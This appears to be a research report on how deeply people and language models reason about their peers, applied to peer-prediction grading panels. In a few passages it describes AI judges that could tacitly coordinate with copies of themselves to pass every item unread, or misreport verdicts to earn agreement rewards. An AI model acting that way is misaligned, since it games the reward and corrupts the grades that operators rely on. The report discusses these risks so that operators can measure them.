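|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and colleagues, τ = 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Arad and Rubinstein, raw choices | 6% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 20% |
| Arad and Rubinstein, level-k fit | 5% | 13% | 39% | 43% | 0% |
| Arad and Rubinstein, cognitive hierarchy fit, τ = 2.36 | 9% | 22% | 26% | 21% | 21% |

The last three rows describe the same 108 students. The level-k fit treats 32% of choices as random and divides the rest among levels 0 to 3. In the cognitive hierarchy fit, everyone at level 3 or above asks for 17, so the students who chose 17 could be at any of those levels. The estimated share of the 108 students who reasoned four or more steps is therefore a fifth under the cognitive hierarchy model and zero under the level-k model.

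Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2017) found a similar pattern in a labour-market game where workers can pay to reveal how productive they are. Levels 2 and 3 were the most common, about 30% of players were at level 1 or below, and 25% were at level 4 or above.

### Does a level carry over to other tasks?

Jurors' levels seem to depend heavily on the situation, so testing each juror once with a guessing game may not tell an operator their level in other settings. *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) cites several experiments, including one by Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in which the distribution of levels changed with what people believed about their opponents.

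Estimates can also vary widely between similar-looking games. In one set of twelve small games that Camerer and colleagues analysed, estimates of τ ranged from 0 to above 11. The zeros came from games where many people chose the equilibrium action even though no number of steps in the model leads to it, so an estimate of zero doesn't mean that the players weren't reasoning. Averages over many games apply more reliably to other games. When Camerer and colleagues predicted each data set using a τ estimated from the others, they lost only a little accuracy.

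Intelligence tests are also not a dependable way to estimate a judge's level of reasoning. Gill and Rosokha (2026) note in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* that several studies link cognitive ability to higher levels, but Georganas and colleagues mostly found no relationship.

### Ability or beliefs

Alaoui and Penta used a tutorial to test whether people stop reasoning early because of limited ability or because they expect others to. Suppose Ann plays at level 3. The experimenters explain the logic of the game to her, but not how people tend to play it, and she then plays against people who haven't had the explanation. If she stopped at level 3 because she expected level-2 opponents, she has no reason to change. If she moves to a higher level, her own understanding must have limited her level before.

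They ran this test and a related one with 180 students in Barcelona, using a version of the 11–20 game. Many students were limited by their own understanding when they faced opponents they considered more sophisticated. The related test varied the stakes and showed that many students also consider their opponents' incentive to think hard. Raising the pay on a panel could therefore change reports in two ways, because each judge has more incentive to think hard and also expects its peers to think harder.

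*Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) found a larger role for beliefs. In the study, 295 students played four-player games from every position. Each game came in two versions that differed only in the labels on the first player's actions. A student who ignores the other players' motives will treat the two versions alike, so one who responds to the relabelling is thinking about those motives, even if their choices show that they don't trust the others to maximise their own payoffs.

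Of the 267 students who could be classified, 60% reasoned about others further than they trusted others to be rational, so lack of ability can't explain where they stopped. Their distrust was often sensible. Among students who reasoned through all four positions, those who assumed others were fully rational had expected earnings of £13.31, compared with £14.61 for those who didn't.

Level-k models assume that all players believe they reason more deeply than everyone else, so they can't describe a juror who suspects that the other jurors are cleverer. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) looked for such people in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* by asking participants to value two games. One paid more, but only to someone who could anticipate a sophisticated opponent. The other paid less, but the opponent had an obviously best action. In these preliminary results,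 about half of the choices were consistent with people being unable to predict their opponent. Around 70% of participants reasoned the same way whether they faced an undergraduate or a PhD student in economics.

A panel judge who can't guess the other verdicts might report honestly or pick whichever verdict looks safest. We can't tell which from the experiment.

People who do form a prediction often expect a mixture of levels, as the cognitive hierarchy model assumes. Fragiadakis and colleagues asked 81 people to forecast how a group of 20 others had played a series of games similar to the 11–20 game. Of these forecasters, 48% expected some players at every step below the highest one they predicted. Their forecasts were also closer to a Poisson distribution than to an even spread. This is decent support for the model, though about half of the forecasters didn't fit the pattern. Arad and Rubinstein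 found no sign of mixed beliefs in their students' written explanations, but people may not bother to mention the minority they expect to behave differently.

### The dispute over the anchor

Any estimate of depth depends on where the analyst assumes reasoning starts. The sharpest dispute concerns a game of hide-and-seek. One player hides a treasure in one of four boxes, labelled A, B, A and A from left to right, and the other opens one box. In equilibrium, both players choose each box with equal probability. Real players favour the third box, and seekers favour it more than hiders do. In one data set, 51% of seekers and 30% of hiders chose it.

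Crawford and Iriberri (2007) explained this with level-k reasoning that starts from whatever stands out. They had to assume that the two end boxes stand out most and the third box least. With that assumption, the model fits the data almost perfectly.

In *Elicited Salience and Salience-Based Level-k*, Wolff tested Crawford and Iriberri's assumption about which boxes people notice. He measured how noticeable each box was in nine experiments, and B stood out most in all of them. When 405 people were just asked to pick a box, 38% picked B and 35% picked the third box, which Crawford and Iriberri had assumed to be the least noticeable. When he anchored the level-k model to the measured salience, it fitted little better than equilibrium did.

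The estimated levels were also very different, even though the players' choices were the same. With the assumed anchor, an estimated 19% of players were at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. With the best-fitting of the measured anchors, the estimates were 38% at level 0, 14% at level 1, 48% at level 3 and none at levels 2 or 4.

Wolff also cites Hargreaves Heap and colleagues (2014), who found that a single account of level 0 couldn't explain both hide-and-seek and games where players try to match or avoid matching. Still, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) conclude in their survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. Wolff's objection is also weak in the 11–20 game, where asking for the most money is an obvious level-0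 choice.

A grading panel usually has no starting point as obvious as 20 shekels. An operator who picks a starting point after seeing the reports can make them fit many depths of reasoning. It's safer to measure the starting point separately, for example by having some judges grade the same items with no reward for agreement.

### Judges who do the task repeatedly

Most of these experiments study people who are new to the game, while many judges grade for months. The evidence on the effect of practice is mixed. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter had people play that game repeatedly and found little learning at best.

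Gill and Rosokha did find a shift. They had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which two players can gain from cooperating over many rounds but each is tempted to defect. Before each game, the students chose one of ten complete strategies. In the first and last games, they also said what they expected others to choose. These stated beliefs help identify a student's level, because two levels can lead to the same choice. Someone who always defects may be at level 1 and expect opponents to choose at random, or at level 2 and expect opponents to always defect.

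Gill and Rosokha classified a substantial fraction of the students as level 1 or level 2. Level 2 was more common in the last game than in the first, and among students who scored higher on a test of logical reasoning. They did not estimate anything above level 2, so their results don't show whether more practice would move people beyond it. One risk for an operator copying the method is that asking people what they expect from others can itself make them reason further, as Camerer and colleagues noticed in some of their own games.

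### When some of the peers are language models

Because people's levels of reasoning depend on their beliefs about others, they may report differently when some of their peers are AI models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-person guessing game with a multiple of two-thirds, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share choosing zero, the equilibrium choice, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

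The order of play weakens this result. Everyone faced the models last, so some of the drop could come from having had more time to think. In one session, participants played this game against people before any of the other guessing games. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is a little closer to significance (p = 0.066).

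Of the eleven students who chose zero against the models, six said the models would reason their way to zero. Another four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Both expectations were wrong, since ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 each chose 50. The mistake was harmless in this game because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50, but it would hurt a judge who is paid for matching its peers.

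These were early models, and people's expectations have probably changed since the students played in April 2024. The experiment also didn't measure which verdict people expect a model to give by default, which on a pass-or-fail panel matters more than depth of reasoning. The results do suggest that telling human judges about AI peers can change their reports even if those peers never influence any item. An operator adding models to a human panel could check this by telling only some of the judges about the models, then comparing the judges' grades on the same items.

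### What to assume for a human panel

A τ of 1.5 is a reasonable starting assumption for a panel of ordinary people doing an unfamiliar task, and it puts most judges between levels 0 and 3. The middle half of Camerer and colleagues' estimates runs from 1 to 2.2, so values in that range are also worth trying. For specialists, judges with long practice or high-stakes tasks, it is reasonable to try values up to about 3.7, the figure for game theorists.

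How much this range matters depends on the scoring rule. The table below applies the range to two earlier examples, assuming that level-0 judges are honest and higher levels follow plain level-k reasoning. One example is the graded score that weights accuracy and closeness to the panel average equally. The other is the pass mark of 0.1 with a reward for matching a peer, where the threshold doubles at every level.

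| Average steps, τ | Graded score: average weight on the judge's own reading (honest: 0.50) | Pass mark: share of items passed (honest: 47%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 43% |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 2.2 | 0.37 | 34% |
| 3.7 | 0.34 | 20% |

Even a poor estimate of depth gives nearly the right answer for the graded score, but with the pass mark, a panel of strategic experts would pass half as many items as a panel of ordinary people. These figures are probably too precise, because the level-0 players in Camerer and colleagues' model choose at random, in games that offer no honest report. The true share of honest judges could be well above or below the 22% that τ = 1.5 implies.

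The operator should test a wider range of anchors than of depths. On a pass-or-fail panel, that means repeating the calculation for judges who start from honest reports, from always passing and from always failing. If the answers differ, a better estimate of τ won't show which one is right.

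## Estimating how deeply AI judges reason about others

AI judges are easier to test than people, because an operator can give a model the same item hundreds of times and change one sentence of the prompt between runs. But the standard games appear in models' training data, so a model that picks a low number in the "guess two-thirds of the average" game may be repeating a known answer instead of working it out.

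Many games also can't reveal how deeply a player reasons, because two levels choose the same action. Zhang and Sarkar give an example from earlier tests of language models, in which two players claim items from a shared pool and both get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-1 player does best by claiming everything the level-0 player doesn't. A level-2 player then claims what level 1 leaves, which is the level-0 player's bundle. In any game with a finite number of actions, some level eventually chooses the same action as a lower one, and on a single pass-or-fail item this happens by level 2 at the latest.

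Zhang and Sarkar therefore built a game, Ring 11–20, in which ten levels lead to ten different actions. Five players sit in a ring and each asks for between 1 and 20 points. They receive what they ask for, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's request, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level 0 player ignores the bonuses and asks for 20, so levels 1 to 3 ask for 17, 14 and 11. Against neighbours who ask for 11, asking for 8 would earn 8 + 10 = 18, asking for 20 would earn 20, and asking for 18 would earn 18 + 3 = 21. Level 4 therefore asks for 18, and levels 5 to 9 ask for 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that only follows the pattern "subtract 3" will answer 8 at level 4, which distinguishes it from a model that works out the best reply.

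They also adapted three known games: the 11–20 game with new numbers, an auction in which both bidders pay their bids, and the Nash demand game, in which two players demand shares of 20 points.

### Following a stated level

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct answers ran from level 1 to level 10. The prompt described the opponent's level in one condition, and in another the models could look up 30 of the opponent's earlier moves. The table gives the range across the four models, using the least noisy of three kinds of move history.

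| Game | Level stated: exact answer | Level stated: within one level | Past moves: exact answer | Past moves: within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49.0–91.0% | 95.5–99.5% | 80.5–90.5% | 81.0–90.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1–86.7% | 80.6–98.3% | 55.0–65.6% | 56.1–71.1% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0–92.5% | 95.5–100% | 10.0–18.0% | 77.5–89.5% |
| Nash demand | 49.0–88.0% | 89.0–94.0% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6.0% |

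When the prompt stated the level, Sonnet had the lowest exact score in every game, and the other three models were right at least 71% of the time. In its written reasoning, Sonnet computed each best response correctly but tended to stop one step too early once the correct answer lay beyond level 4. The prompt's wording also changes at that point, from describing opponents in ordinary language, such as "a moderately sophisticated thinker", to naming their level by number. Either the depth or the wording could explain the shortfall.

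For all four models, the move that a model predicted for its opponent in its reasoning nearly always matched the level of its own move. Operators may therefore be able to learn what a judge predicts its peers will do by reading its reasoning. The true rate of agreement is probably somewhat lower, because Zhang and Sarkar could compare predictions with moves only where the reasoning was clear enough to read.

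### Inferring a level from past play

The low scores in the right half of the table may reflect the scoring method more than a failure to work out how an opponent thinks. Zhang and Sarkar added random errors to the opponents' moves, with serious errors rarer than minor ones, but counted an answer as correct only if it was the best reply to an opponent who made no errors.

Their formula for the errors can be used to calculate what each reply would earn. In the Nash demand game, a level-4 opponent demands 16 about 46% of the time and usually demands less otherwise. The "correct" reply of 15 earns 5.6 points on average, because it gets nothing whenever the opponent demands 15 or slightly less. Demanding 12 earns 8.9. In the auction, a level-4 opponent bids 4 about 63% of the time. The "correct" bid of 5 earns 4.0, while a bid of 6 earns 4.9. A model that maximises its payoff would therefore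 be placed exactly one level too high, and most of the auction answers were at or near that level.

The modified 11–20 game also fits this explanation. A level-4 opponent in that game makes its exact level-4 move about 94% of the time, so the "correct" reply also scores best, and models usually found it. The one striking exception was against the deepest opponent, where Zhang and Sarkar expected a request of 50 but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 default, but asking for 70 guarantees 70 points, while asking for 50 would earn about 68 on average. An auditor who gives judges a record of their peers' reports should check which report would have scored best against that record, as well as which level each judge's report matches.

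Some models wrote out what the opponent was thinking about them, with sentences such as "the opponent expects me to choose X". Nothing in the prompt suggested this when it offered only past moves. All four models were more accurate when they did it:

| Model | Accuracy without such a statement | Accuracy with one | Share of trials with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 10.4% | 21.4% | 65.7% |
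| Gemma 4 31B | 15.7% | 20.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 12.4% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% | 40.3% | 6.0% |

These results don't show that asking a judge to take its peers' view would improve its predictions. The models wrote these sentences unprompted, and may have done so more often in games where the expected answer was easier to reach. Sonnet wrote them least often, yet its overall accuracy, a weighted average of its two figures, was the highest at about 21%, against 17–18% for the others.

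### Different guesses for different opponents

Models also change their play when told only what kind of opponent they face. Kyung-Hoon Kim had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the two-thirds game in October 2025 for *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*. The prompt said the opponents were humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for a total of 4,200 trials.

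Kim classed 21 models as distinguishing between the opponents. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. Twelve of them had a median of 0 against AIs, while others had a median that fell but stayed above 0, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 20 to 9. The words "like you" lowered the average of the models' medians by only about one further point, partly because many were already at zero.

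The remaining seven were mostly older or smaller models. GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 against everyone, Claude 3 Haiku 33 and GPT-4.1 nano 0. But two of the seven reacted to the opponent. Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed 16 against humans and 10 against AIs, and its Lite version guessed 15 and 3. Kim set these two aside because their guesses rose again when the prompt said "like you".

A guess of 20 is sensible against people, since it would be exactly right if they averaged 30, and the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment averaged 29. Against the AI models in this study, the guess of 0 was a little too low. If all 28 models had played one another, each using its average guess, the group average would have been 8.6 and the winning target 5.8. A judge that assumes its AI peers are perfect reasoners may likewise misjudge a panel that includes cheaper models.

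Kim interprets the pattern as evidence about how models see themselves, but a model could produce it without any view of itself. People who write about the two-thirds game often say that perfectly rational players choose 0, so a model that associates "AI" with "rational" would respond in the same way.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave models more detailed descriptions of their opponents. Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini played 16 versions of the game taken from earlier human experiments. Nagel's students averaged 36.7 in the two-thirds version, so the best guess against similar students would have been 24.5. The models' averages ranged from 2.8 for Llama to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini, so all five overestimated how deeply such students reason.

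The error varied across models. When the target was half the average, Nagel's students averaged 27, so the best guess was 13.5. Claude came close with an average of 12.7, while both GPT models guessed around 20. The prompt told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so some models may have answered as a student would instead of predicting what students would guess.

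Descriptions of the opponents' ability had large effects. Some versions said that the opponents had scored high or low on the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. With a target of half the average, Claude's average guess was 5.4 against high scorers and 21.0 against low scorers, and Gemini's were 0.1 and 16.6. But in a version with 16 undergraduates, rewriting the prompt with synonyms, which should have made no difference, moved Llama's average from 2.8 to 17.8. Testing a judge with a single prompt therefore can't establish that it responds to its peers' ability.

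### Models that keep to one level

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026), Teo reached a much less favorable conclusion about Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo argues that each model retrieves a level of reasoning it associates with a type of game, then keeps to that level.

Most of the evidence comes from a ten-round public goods game. Each of four players has 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a shared pot returns 0.4 to each player. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its own tokens. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the Qwen models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Even when the prompt pointed out the final round, the 32B model kept contributing as before at all but one of the temperatures tested, although there was no future cooperation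 left to protect.

Flat contributions are weaker evidence than they seem that the models failed to update. The models played with copies of themselves, and a player willing to match the others has little reason to cut back if the others haven't. Teo also asked the models directly how much they would contribute if the others averaged a given amount. For each extra token in that average, the 32B model contributed between 0.47 and 0.70 more, close to the usual human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The 1.5B model contributed at most 0.23 more. So the larger model could respond to a statement about its peers, even though its contributions didn't decline over the rounds as people's did.

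In the two-thirds game, the 32B model guessed 44.4 at every temperature. That guess is less than one step of reasoning from the usual starting point of 50, but two steps from the top of the scale, since 44.4 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100. The same guess can therefore indicate shallow or moderate reasoning depending on the starting point, as with the human hide-and-seek players.

Older models also seemed to reason shallowly in two earlier studies. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted cognitive hierarchy models to the choices of six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, in 15 small games. Their average reasoning level ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 and barely changed with the opponent. The level rose for all six when they could see earlier rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed level, although these were different models. It fell for five of the six when they first discussed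 the game with another copy of the same model.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models and allowed for noisy choices. In their model, a player at level k chooses an action with a probability proportional to

exp(γ k U)

where U is the action's expected payoff and γ is how sharply players respond to payoffs in that game. A level-0 player chooses at random, and deeper players make fewer costly mistakes. Jia and colleagues then found the average level and the γ that best explained how often a model chose each action. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games, but no model led in all of them. Assigning the model a persona changed the estimates too. GPT-4o, for example, reasoned more deeply when the prompt gave it female traits. An operator who gives judges personas to make a panel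 more varied may be varying their strategic depth as well.

### How much knowing the opponent is worth

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new two-player card games with betting to avoid familiar games. They tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which they added in September 2026. The models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games, with no memory of earlier matches and no information about their opponents.

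Another model read 9,778 samples of the players' reasoning and rated how much they considered the opponent, their own private information and their plans for later moves. Models that planned more won more chips in games that demanded planning, and models that considered their private information more won more chips in games that demanded careful use of it. But models that thought more about the opponent did not win more chips in the games where the opponent mattered most.

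In a separate test, models played against fixed computer programs, and telling them the program's strategy raised their winnings by 0.72 chips a game, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 1.30. For comparison, about three chips separated the best and worst models in the tournament. In five games that they could solve exactly, Shadarevian and colleagues rated play from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best. With disclosure, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to 1.02 and Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to 1.01, where values above 1 reflect sampling error. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, couldn't use the information and stayed at 0.53.

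These results don't carry over directly to a panel that rewards agreement. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a match of one deal leaves little opportunity to learn about an opponent. The games are also zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and such games have a strategy that is safe against any opponent. In the 27 games the researchers solved, the strongest models broke even against equilibrium play without knowing anything about their opponents. Judges who earn points for matching have no such safe report.

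### Which report models start from

If a panel rewards agreement, its judges' anchor matters more than their depth of reasoning, so it would help to know which options models favour when nothing else distinguishes the options. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question has several answers and no correct one. The models were told to pick an answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to coordinate with an unseen partner.

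When simply picking an option, the models agreed with one another more than people did. This gap shrank when they had to guess or coordinate, and people coordinated clearly better on the Nottingham questions. People shift towards answers they expect others to find meaningful. The models relied more on the order and structure of the options, and favoured the middle ones on the Nottingham questions. Asking for the most culturally relevant option brought the models up to human levels, while asking for the most salient one helped little.

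More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote long arguments and then chose whichever option came first in a randomly ordered list. A judge with no strong view of an item might do the same with "pass" and "fail", so a panel could converge on whichever verdict the form lists first.

Copies of one model have an extra advantage in matching each other's choices. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, then had them play single rounds without communicating. They rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first label wouldn't be mistaken for coordination. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium benchmark in almost every kind of two-player game. Many of the 11 smaller open-weight models did well when both players gained from choosing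 the same action. When the players needed to choose different actions, several scored close to the worst possible result because the copies kept making the same choice. Coordination was much poorer in team games with four to six players, which only the open-weight models played.

The ability to settle on a shared action without communicating is a risk in a grading panel. Under the first candy table, judges earn more by always passing items than by grading honestly, so two copies of a model with this ability could both settle on always passing without reading the item. Sinishaw and colleagues' players had no items to grade, so their results don't show how often judges would do this.

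### What would reconcile the results

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Recent models can carry out many steps of reasoning when the prompt tells them how many steps their peers use. Otherwise, they choose a depth based on cues in the prompt, such as the word "AI" or a test score. This is compatible with Teo's claim that models retrieve a level for each type of situation, because changing the description changes the type. The Qwen experiments mostly concern what happens after the initial choice, when the description stays the same and only the history grows.

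Some of the remaining gap is due to the age of the models. Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and Kim's newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Teo notes that a benchmark of larger models found that they did defect in the last round, and suggests that this ability appears in models larger than those tested. Zhang and Sarkar's four models are from 2026, but none was the strongest available. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 appear only in the betting games, which give no estimate of reasoning level.

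It is harder to tell whether models that react to a description are reasoning about their peers or repeating an association. Giving models Kim's three descriptions in the Ring 11–20 game would help distinguish the two. A model that has only learned that rational players choose 0 could not apply that association there, while one that expects AI peers to reason further should still move to a later action in the sequence.

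Neither explanation makes the reports safe to rely on. A judge that passes a flawed proof because it associates AI graders with leniency does the same damage as one that passes it because it worked out that its peers would.

### Measuring one's own judges

Published reasoning levels vary with the model, the game and the wording, so they are a poor guide to how deeply a particular panel of judges reasons. An operator can measure this for its own judges in five steps.

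1. **Find the default report.** Have each judge grade about 200 varied items, with no mention of peers or rewards. Add some items that give it almost nothing to go on, such as a blank or garbled answer, to see which verdict it falls back on. List "pass" first in half the runs and "fail" first in the other half.

2. **Ask what it expects from its peers.** In a separate conversation, so that the question can't influence its grades, ask for the probability that another judge would pass each item. Compare the answers with the break-even belief for the panel's scoring rule, which was 47.8% in the first candy example.

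3. **Measure depth on a scale that can show it.** Pass-or-fail verdicts can't, so ask for grades from 0 to 100 and pair the judge with one peer. Tell both that the best score goes to a grade exactly 10 points below the other's, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance from that target. If the judge's default grade is 80 and it expects its peer to start from the same grade, level 1 reports 70, level 2 reports 60, and so on down to 0 at level 8. The average drop from the default, divided by 10, estimates the level. A judge that stays at 80 may be unable to work out the answer or unwilling to misreport. To tell which, state the peer's level and ask what grade would score best, without asking the judge to submit it.

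4. **Change only the description of the peers.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 with peers described as people, other AI models, copies of the judge, honest graders, and graders who pass nearly everything. Then collect verdicts under the panel's real scoring rule with the same descriptions. Write each description in two ways. If two wordings of "other AI models" differ as much as "people" and "other AI models" do, the test hasn't detected a response to the peers.

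5. **Allow for noise.** With 200 independent items per description, a 10-point difference in pass rates is about two standard errors when the rates are near 50%. Running one item 200 times is much weaker evidence. When Zhang and Sarkar allowed for repeated trials that shared a prompt, the uncertainty on each model's accuracy was typically about four times as wide. If the grades are scattered, the operator can fit a noisy-choice model like that of Jia and colleagues, replacing its random level-0 player with the default from step 1.

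The measurements apply only to the model version and prompt used in the test. If judges on the real panel will see past results, the test should also show them past results, in the same form and for several rounds, because a judge that ignores a description of its peers may still respond to their record.

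## What people reported when they were paid for agreement

The calculations suggest that many people will stop reporting what they saw if they are paid for agreeing. Gao and colleagues ran the first controlled online test of this, using the candy game that the numbers in the earlier pass-or-fail examples came from.

### The trick-or-treat experiment

The players were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each played a child who secretly gets a candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The candy was either an M&M, which corresponds to a "pass" impression on the earlier panel, or a gummy bear, which corresponds to a "fail".

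Gao and colleagues tested four payment rules on groups of three or four strangers, plus a fifth treatment in which each person played alone for a flat reward of 0.90 a round. After an 11-page tutorial and a quiz, each group played 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after every round. Each player earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. In all, 1,988 people played 861 games.

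A single claim doesn't reveal a player's strategy. Somebody who gets M&M's and says so may be honest, or may say "M&M's" every time. Gao and colleagues therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which each player follows an unseen strategy and has a fixed chance of switching to another after each round. A strategy is defined by the probability of claiming M&M's after getting M&M's and the probability of claiming M&M's after getting a gummy bear. The fitting procedure finds the strategies and switching chances that best explain the claims, without using a preset definition of an honest player.

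Under the first payment rule, one of the four best-fitting strategies was still nearly perfect honesty (0.99, 0.04). The others were always claiming M&M's (1.00, 0.99), mostly claiming gummy bears (0.13, 0.09), and a mixture (0.82, 0.45). A simpler method, which looked for groups whose claims fitted one pattern from some round until the end, gave almost identical results.

### What the groups settled on

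The first rule pays the most when everybody claims M&M's. The share of groups in which everybody did so rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. A third of the players used this strategy throughout, and another third switched to it. About 15% of players were honest in every round.

Gao and colleagues then tried paying the same for any match, hoping that two equally good options would make it harder to coordinate. The share of players who started out honest rose to 32%, from 16% under the first rule, but in 36% of groups everyone ended up claiming gummy bears, the slightly more common candy. In the exit survey, players said they had deliberately chosen gummy bears once they realised that the others were more likely to have them.

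The third and fourth rules compare each player with three peers and pay the most for agreeing with two of them but not all three. Under the third, a player in a unanimous group can earn more by dissenting. Under the fourth, unanimous groups earn very little.

| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same candy | Tipping share towards M&M's | Tipping share towards gummy bears | Groups that settled on fixed claims | Groups that settled on honesty |
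|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M&M's pay most | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | 21% | 19% | about 46%, all M&M's | 5% at most |
| 2. Any match pays the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | 25% | 15% | 36%, all gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3. Dissent from a unanimous group pays | 0.91 | 0.80 | 29% | 22% | under 5%, three against one | none |
| 4. Unanimous groups earn little | 0.50 | 0.15 | 5% | 41% | under 2%, all M&M's | none |

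(The tipping shares for the last two rules extend the earlier calculation to three peers, each of whom has the same chance of always making one claim.)

The last two rules stopped groups from settling on one candy, but no group became honest. When players got flat pay and had no peers, two-thirds were honest in every round, although they had nothing to gain from it.

### How much the calculations explain

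The tipping shares correctly predict which way players moved under the second and fourth rules. Under the second rule, it takes fewer habitual claimers to tip a group towards gummy bears than towards M&M's, and nearly all the players who stopped reporting honestly switched to gummy bears.

The fourth rule's incentives for honesty are much more lopsided. If everyone else is honest, a player with a gummy bear earns 0.39 on average by reporting it and 0.37 by claiming M&M's. Gummy bears are the more common candy, so more than half the time players had almost no reason to be honest, even though the rule was designed to punish uniform claims. By the end, 26% of players always claimed M&M's, while no strategy in the model's results was close to always claiming gummy bears.

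The calculation was wrong about the third rule. It predicted that this rule would be a little safer than the first, and that honesty would remain a player's best response even if half of their peers flipped coins and the rest were honest. Yet more than half of the players made nearly random claims. Gao and colleagues suspect that some of them couldn't decide what to do under such a complicated rule. Calculating a tipping share means assuming that judges can work out their best response, so a scheme that is robust in theory may still fail if judges don't understand it.

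Level-k reasoning also predicts the right direction if level-0 players are assumed to choose by coin flip. A level-1 player should then always claim M&M's under the first and fourth rules, and be indifferent under the other two. But a player who just looked for the largest payment, 1.50, would behave the same way, because it is available only for claiming M&M's under the first and fourth rules, and for claiming either candy under the second and third.

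Level-k explains the results poorly when its starting point is the behavior measured in the flat-pay treatment. Two-thirds of the flat-pay players were honest, and none of the other strategies the model identified among them was close to always claiming M&M's. Under the first rule, a player who expected others to behave this way would have had no reason to claim M&M's after getting a gummy bear. Players must have either expected the payment table to change what others did or reacted to the table without thinking about others at all.

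Level-k also doesn't explain why the M&M's groups became much more common over time, because it describes a single response to fixed beliefs. Players seem to have learned from their own groups. By the end of the first treatment, about two-thirds of players were always claiming M&M's. If these players had been randomly distributed across groups, they would have made up the whole of about 30% of groups, but they made up the whole of 46%.

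Small groups make this kind of learning easy. In a group of three, one player who always claims M&M's makes up half of everyone else's peers, far above the tipping share of 21%. A player can even gain by starting the trend. Doing so in an otherwise honest group earns the player 0.73 a round instead of 0.91, but everyone earns 1.50 once the others follow. The gain from one round of full coordination therefore covers the loss from about three rounds of leading. A level-k player would never lead like this, because it takes its peers' behaviour as given.

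Gao and colleagues suggest reshuffling the groups every round in a future experiment. An operator could do the same with a panel of AI judges, and could also stop showing judges their peers' past reports. Either change would make it harder for one judge to lead the others, though judges could still guess which report would earn the highest reward.

### Objections to the experiment

Honest reporting took the players no effort, since anybody can tell M&M's from gummy bears. Flat pay might have done much worse if they had needed to work to find out which candy they had. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honest reporting takes much more effort than strategic reporting. This isn't obvious, because a judge who passes every essay avoids the effort of reading them, so such tasks also make it more tempting to give the same report every time.

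Players also read in the story that they could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check, which made it clear that lying was acceptable. Gao and colleagues included this because Mechanical Turk workers often expect to be punished for misbehaviour. Two-thirds of the flat-pay players never lied, so permission alone doesn't explain the results. But it may have made players more willing to report whatever paid more than, for example, an examiner told to mark honestly would be.

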